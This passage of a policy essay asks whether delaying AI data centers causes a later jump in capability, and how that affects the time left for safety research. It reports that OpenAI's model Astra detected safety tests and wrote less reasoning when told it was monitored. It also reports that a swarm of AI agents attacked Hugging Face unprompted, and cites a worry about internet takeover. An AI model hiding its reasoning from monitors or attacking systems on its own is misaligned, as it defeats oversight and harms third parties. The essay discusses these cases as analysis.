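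The jump would be larger if some methods worked only on more hardware than developers had. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is the amount of training compute. Once A reaches T, better methods don't help until T also rises. Suppose both start at 10, so effective compute is 100. During the delay, researchers raise A to 90, but effective compute stays at 100 because T is still 10. When the delay ends and T rises to 15, effective compute jumps to 225. Without the new methods, it would have reached only 150.

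This would be an overhang of ideas as well as chips, and it's the best version of the argument from better methods. But it requires researchers to spend the delay developing methods they can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to check whether they worked.

### Testing ideas takes compute

Gundlach and colleagues studied where past improvements in methods came from. They started from an estimate that language models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In one set of experiments, they removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the ones they tested made models about 8 times more efficient, although multiplying the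 individual gains would give 22 times.

They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. They trained models of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew as the models got better.

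Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales: the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. For very small runs, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including energy shortages, could substantially slow progress in methods.

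If so, a delay that kept training runs from growing would also slow the improvements that people usually credit to cleverness. It would also make the value of new ideas harder to recognize. A researcher who had compared transformers and LSTMs only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement, but little sign that it would grow to a factor of hundreds in larger models. After a shortage, researchers would still have to run large experiments to learn which ideas were important.

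This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models were tiny by 2023 standards, and a small error in the exponent for LSTMs would change the result a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical analysis of published models, found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. They cite an estimate that this training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

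A second line of evidence concerns how easily researchers can do without compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how much each company increased its compute per employee in response. A value above 1 means that more work by researchers can make up for less compute fairly easily, while a value near 0 means that researchers can do almost nothing without compute.

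The estimate is 2.58 in one model and about 0 in another. The first model counts all research compute equally. The second counts the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, on the theory that small experiments reveal too little about big ones. Each full-size experiment takes more compute as models grow.

The effect of delaying data centers depends heavily on which model is right. In the first, researchers would keep improving their methods during a shortage, so ending the shortage would change little. In the second, a shortage slows research, but new chips don't necessarily speed it up. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research and its largest training run takes 10, so it can run ten full-size experiments. If it doubles both, it can still run only ten. Research would speed up only if the company used its new chips to run more experiments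 rather than to train a bigger model.

The data are too limited to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this assumption nearly fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

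### When the researchers are AI systems

A jump in capability is most plausible if AI systems do most AI research. A company could start a million copies of an AI on the day a data center opens, much faster than it could hire as many scientists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems could do AI research as well as experts and cost as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

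With 50 percent more compute, a developer could run 3 million AI researchers instead of 2 million. But it wouldn't have to wait for new data centers to add them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company with automated research would use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers, and 35 percent for their experiments. The company could double its AI workforce by moving another 5 to 10 percent of its compute from other uses. During a delay in building data centers, it would run short of compute for experiments long before it ran short of AI researchers.

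The effect of the new hardware then depends on the same dispute about experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's first model, 50 percent more compute could support 50 percent more AI researchers and 50 percent more compute for experiments. Research would go 50 percent faster if none of the extra work was redundant. If enough of it was redundant that doubling the effort made research only 1.4 times as fast, research would go about 22 percent faster. In the second model, research wouldn't go any faster if the company also made its training runs 50 percent larger.

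Faster research would lead to AI that is better at doing research, which would make research faster still. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback loop could keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities: how much methods improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when methods improve. If the product is more than 1, each round of improvement is bigger than the last.

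Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at 6.5. The second would therefore have to be more than about 0.15, meaning each additional point on the capabilities index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They have no good measurement of this, but engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since AI coding tools became useful. That works out at roughly 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was probably too high.

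At that value, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. A loop of this strength can't accelerate by itself, but it would magnify a sudden increase in hardware. If each round of improvement is 0.56 times as large as the one before, the rounds add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the first one. The table shows the eventual effect of a 50% increase in hardware for loops of different strengths, assuming the strength stays constant.

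| Strength of the loop | Total effect compared with the first round | Eventual increase in effective compute | Gain on the index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 2.5 times | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 times | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 58 times | 26 |

So the same stockpile could have minor or very serious effects, depending on how good AI systems were at research when the delay ended. The loop would take time to have its full effect, since each round requires experiments and perhaps a new training run. It would also slow progress during the delay, because developers with less hardware than they would otherwise have had would have weaker AI systems to do research. That would leave more to catch up on.

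Above a strength of 1, the table no longer applies, because progress could accelerate without new hardware. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that this would happen once AI did all the research. If nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Releasing stored chips would make such an acceleration faster, but preventing their release wouldn't prevent the acceleration.

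Many obstacles could keep AI research from speeding itself up. One is a shortage of compute for training or experiments, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out of its model of this process. Another is that some parts of the work might be hard to automate. Suppose a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes, and AI researchers make only the second ten times more efficient. The run still needs 55 percent of its original compute, so its overall efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8. Even if the second process needed no compute at all, the run would only be twice as efficient.

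### How far automation had come in 2026

AI systems did far more of this work in 2026 than a year earlier. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI coding systems grew a hundredfold in the six months to July.

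These are the companies' own figures, and writing code isn't the same as deciding what to try. Anthropic has some evidence on the latter from comparing its researchers' decisions with those of its Claude models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

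The experiment most relevant to a sudden release of chips is by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR tested whether spending more on AI agents led to more discoveries. The agents had to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors told METR that a 1 percent improvement took about $2,500 worth of work. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but they had nearly stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars in a run.

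If AI researchers generally worked like that, a million more of them would mostly look for the same easy improvements and then get stuck. But the estimate for the agents comes from one run on one problem, and better models may get stuck later. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

The date on which a delay ends could therefore matter more than the number of chips in storage. Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI systems will be automating research projects that take people months. A one-year national delay starting in January 2027 would end before then, when 50% more compute might still be worth only a few months of progress. After a two-year delay, which would end after mid-2028, developers might have no more usable chips in storage than after a one-year delay,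 but AI systems could be much better at using them to make further progress.

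## Is later but faster progress more dangerous?

Suppose a delay does end in a jump in AI capability. If the jump only brings developers to where they would have been without the delay, dangerous AI still can't arrive any earlier. But the jump can leave people less time with the systems that come just before the dangerous ones. The delay does net harm only if that lost time was worth more than the time the delay gained.

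### A twelve-month halt

In a hypothetical example, AI would progress steadily from its present level to a dangerous one in 24 months, but all progress stops for the first 12. The effect of this pause depends on how much of the lost progress developers make up afterward.

| Case | Dangerous level reached | Months stuck at today's level | Months of rising capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Month 24 | 0 | 24 |
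| Halt, full catch-up | Month 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Halt, half catch-up | Month 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Halt, no catch-up | Month 36 | 12 | 24 |

With full catch-up, people get 12 extra months with today's systems and lose 12 months with better ones. With no catch-up, they get the 12 extra months and lose nothing. If developers regain a share c of the progress lost in a halt of H months, then

month of danger = 24 + (1 − c) × H

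months of rising capability = 24 − c × H

Catch-up alone can't raise c above 1, so it can't make dangerous AI arrive before month 24. An earlier arrival would require developers to overshoot, ending up further ahead than if nobody had stopped them. Stored chips can't cause an overshoot, because factories would have made at least as many chips without the delay. A security scare might, if it led a government to spend heavily on AI. If c were 1.25, dangerous AI would arrive at month 21, after only nine months of rising capability.

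The example assumes that everyone knows where the dangerous level is, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the overhang argument often depends on the same assumption. Suppose danger begins after 10 months' worth of progress instead of 24. Without the halt, AI reaches that level at month 10. With the halt and an instant catch-up, AI passes it at month 12, when the halt ends. The halt delays dangerous AI by two months, but nobody gets experience with systems between today's and the dangerous ones.

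Delaying data centers is milder than a complete halt because developers keep working with the machines they have. If a one-year national block on powering up data centers ended with a 50 percent rise in computing power, the rise would be worth about two months of ordinary progress with existing methods. The block would also have put developers roughly two months behind by the time it ended. Anyone who predicts a huge jump after a delay should therefore also accept that the delay held back a lot of progress.

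### Why the later months might be worth more

Belrose's case against a pause depends on feedback. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time. They need to see what an AI does wrong, work out a correction and test it before a much more capable AI arrives. If each new system is only a little better than the last, researchers can also use the older, already tested system to help align the new one. A sudden jump in capability leaves them less time for this work.

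She also pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, and she thinks they learned very little about aligning powerful systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a similar view of early research but draws a different conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants to slow down so that researchers have time to study them.

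AI Impacts also expects time to be more valuable shortly before powerful AI arrives. By then people should have a clearer idea of what it looks like, and governments may be more willing to act. Auditors and standard-setters could also use the time to prepare.

A company can share an unreleased intermediate system with safety researchers, but most people adapt to AI only when it is in wide use, although a frightening demonstration can prompt some adaptation. Delaying data centers makes wide use harder while the delay lasts. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof objects to data center moratoria partly because they would slow the spread of less capable AI, and institutions would lose a chance to find their own weak points.

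Researchers don't always learn more from more capable systems. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which detected that it was being tested about half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought (its written reasoning), it wrote down much less. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model detects the test. Still, researchers discovered this problem by studying a strong model, and they might never have seen it in a weak one.

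Nobody has measured how much the later months are worth. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A note about differential technological development* considered the time between people first understanding the basic shape of human-level AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They guessed that each doubling of that time could be worth something like 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Suppose the dangerous level in the example is superintelligence. If people already had that understanding when the halt began, full catch-up would lose nothing by this measure, because the period would still last 24 months. If the halt delayed that understanding from soon after month 0 to just after month 12, the period would shrink from about 24 months to 12, and 0.5 to 1 percent of the future's value would be lost. Another participant expected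 the period to be negative, because somebody would build superintelligence before anyone understood how it worked.

### Work that takes years in any case

Nate Soares, who thinks the most important safety work has to happen in sequence, wrote the post that started this discussion. He and Yudkowsky refer to his earlier writing on the subject when they answer the overhang argument.

Soares illustrates his view with a toy model in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Teams can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces. This is true even if the change lets researchers finish all the divisible work.

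His example is developing the right concepts for thinking about minds. A field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers to replace its founders' framework, and extra funding or better AI models may not speed that up much.

For work like this, the effect of the halt in the 24-month example depends on when danger arrives. With half catch-up, researchers have 30 months instead of 24. With full catch-up, they have 24 months, the same as without a halt, so the halt neither helps nor hurts them. But researchers who learn mainly from intermediate systems lose 12 months of rising capability with full catch-up. People can therefore agree about how fast AI would catch up and still disagree about whether the delay would do any harm.

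Several readers doubted that alignment is as sequential as Soares believes. One said that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Belrose's complaint about theoretical research applies here too, since extra years of theory are worth little if it can't succeed without better models to study.

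Soares's argument is a strong reason not to hurry AI, but only a modest reason for a short delay. In his toy model, a one-year delay makes a difference only if the research would otherwise finish less than a year too late. With his numbers, much longer delays would be more appealing.

### When a delay backfires

By Christiano's rule of thumb, a halt does net harm if the months lost to catch-up are worth more in total than the months the halt adds. If progress catches up fully, the later months only have to be slightly more valuable for safety work than the added ones, but if it makes up only half the delay, they have to be more than twice as valuable.

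*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the loss also depends on how quickly developers could use up the backlog. If the period when researchers learn most would normally last two years, and the backlog lets developers get through it in 18 months, researchers lose six months. They lose nothing if it still takes two years. According to the essay, they would probably lose little.

The essay says a sharp jump would be much less surprising if a delay held back only one input while everything else continued at the same speed. A facility delay does something close to this, so some of the essay's reassurance doesn't apply to data centers.

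The rate at which sites open is another reason to worry less about faster progress. After a one-year ban on starting construction, builders might take five years to clear the backlog of chips, so developers couldn't use the backlog to rush through a two-year stretch of progress.

A block on energization is riskier, because finished sites could start up within weeks. If the resulting jump were worth two months of progress, researchers would gain about two months early on but lose up to two of the later, more valuable months. If those later months were three times as valuable, the net loss would equal up to about four months' work with today's systems. On these assumptions the delay would do net harm, but much less than a complete halt with full catch-up. The harm would be greater if AI systems were doing most AI research by then.

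### Now, or near the danger?

In an essay, Felipecalerof calls the period when preparation is most useful a "critical window". A halt that ends before this window opens does not lengthen it. If progress then speeds up to make up for the delay, the window might even be shorter. This risk is greatest when the window opens soon after the halt ends, because a longer gap gives the faster progress time to slow down again.

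Moving the 12-month halt to different dates shows how much the timing matters. In this table, AI returns to its old path as soon as the halt ends, and the critical window is the last six months' worth of progress before AI becomes dangerous.

| Halt begins | Systems available during the halt | Dangerous level reached | Time spent in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | None | Month 24 | 6 months |
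| Month 0 | Today's | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Month 12 | Halfway to danger | Month 24 | None |
| Month 18 | Three-quarters of the way | Month 30 | 12 months, all at its lower edge |

A halt that begins at month 12 is the worst for the window, because AI stays halfway to dangerous for a year and then skips the levels of capability in between. A halt that begins at month 18 delays dangerous AI by six months even with full catch-up, because it would otherwise have arrived during the halt. The later halt also gives researchers a year with highly capable systems, although they never see the ones that come just before dangerous AI.

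No government could choose confidently between months 12 and 18, because nobody knows when the window will open. So felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can adjust, such as a slowly rising cap on computing for AI research. Such a limit should begin before the window opens and last until it closes.

Staying in the window also has dangers. Thieves have more time to steal a powerful model, and other developers have more time to build one. As chips and methods improve, exceeding the limit gets cheaper and the reward for breaking the rules grows. Felipecalerof therefore warns in an essay that time in the window could do net harm if nobody uses it well.

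A moratorium on construction is especially hard to time. If data centers take 18 months to build, a one-year ban on new projects, imposed today, would stop new openings from month 18 to month 30. In the 24-month example, this gap would cover the last six months before danger, and the stored chips would come into use too late to speed up progress in those months. But in the earlier construction model, the ban would only reduce the capacity running at month 24 from 40 gigawatts to 35, a difference worth less than three weeks of progress. A ban imposed in month 18 would not affect computing power until month 36.

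People who want to slow AI disagree about when to start. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks an early pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

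Others want governments to prepare now and slow AI later if the evidence calls for it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, proposes incentives to move resources elsewhere if AI research passes a specified danger threshold. Carlsmith gives another reason to expect stronger action later: political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

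### "An extra year or two"

By the summer of 2026, many AI developers were asking for more time. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models without stopping it. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached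 critical levels, and developers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants AI companies to use the time to work on alignment and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), test and evaluate models for longer, and improve what he calls "operational excellence". Altman said that he agreed about the need for pacing and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

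Amodei and Belrose both think safety researchers learn most from capable models. In 2023, Belrose opposed a pause because it would have frozen research at the level of GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants a slowdown at what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". So the value of intermediate systems for safety research can be a reason to slow down while those systems exist.

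Lifland thinks a slowdown of a year or two isn't nearly enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably an agreement with China. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also rejects the idea that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough. If they are right, how long a delay postpones the danger matters more than losing a month or two of intermediate systems.

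Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Anthropic also barred any new model that advanced the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei asked Congress to require a restriction of 60 to 90 days.

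Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how far such measures would move the dates when AI research and nearly all white-collar work are fully automated.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

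These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the rapid progress. The six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A facility delay has the same weakness, since it also slows only one part of AI development. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new model, including those closest to having dangerous capabilities.

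Competition limits how much time any of these measures can gain. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies slowed down for a year or two, they could therefore lose their whole lead over China. He hopes to preserve the lead with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

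Most of these proposals limit how companies use computers but leave them free to build data centers. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve users. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* would pause frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current AI could produce years of economic growth during such a pause, but that this would require more data centers.

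Those extra data centers would add to the overhang when the pause ended. Delaying data centers avoids this problem and is also easier to check than a pause, because inspectors can see whether a company is putting up a building. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

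But a building ban doesn't direct anyone to do safety work. In Asterisk, Purser asks what supporters of the Sanders moratorium plan to do with the time they gain. Purser suggests that Congress could protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund an AI safety institute with the power to test the most advanced models, none of which requires a moratorium. Legislators could use the delay to work on the protections that the Sanders bill demands, but safety researchers also need computing power. During a shortage, a company might cut their experiments before it cut service to paying customers, unless the government required it to continue the experiments or paid for the computers.
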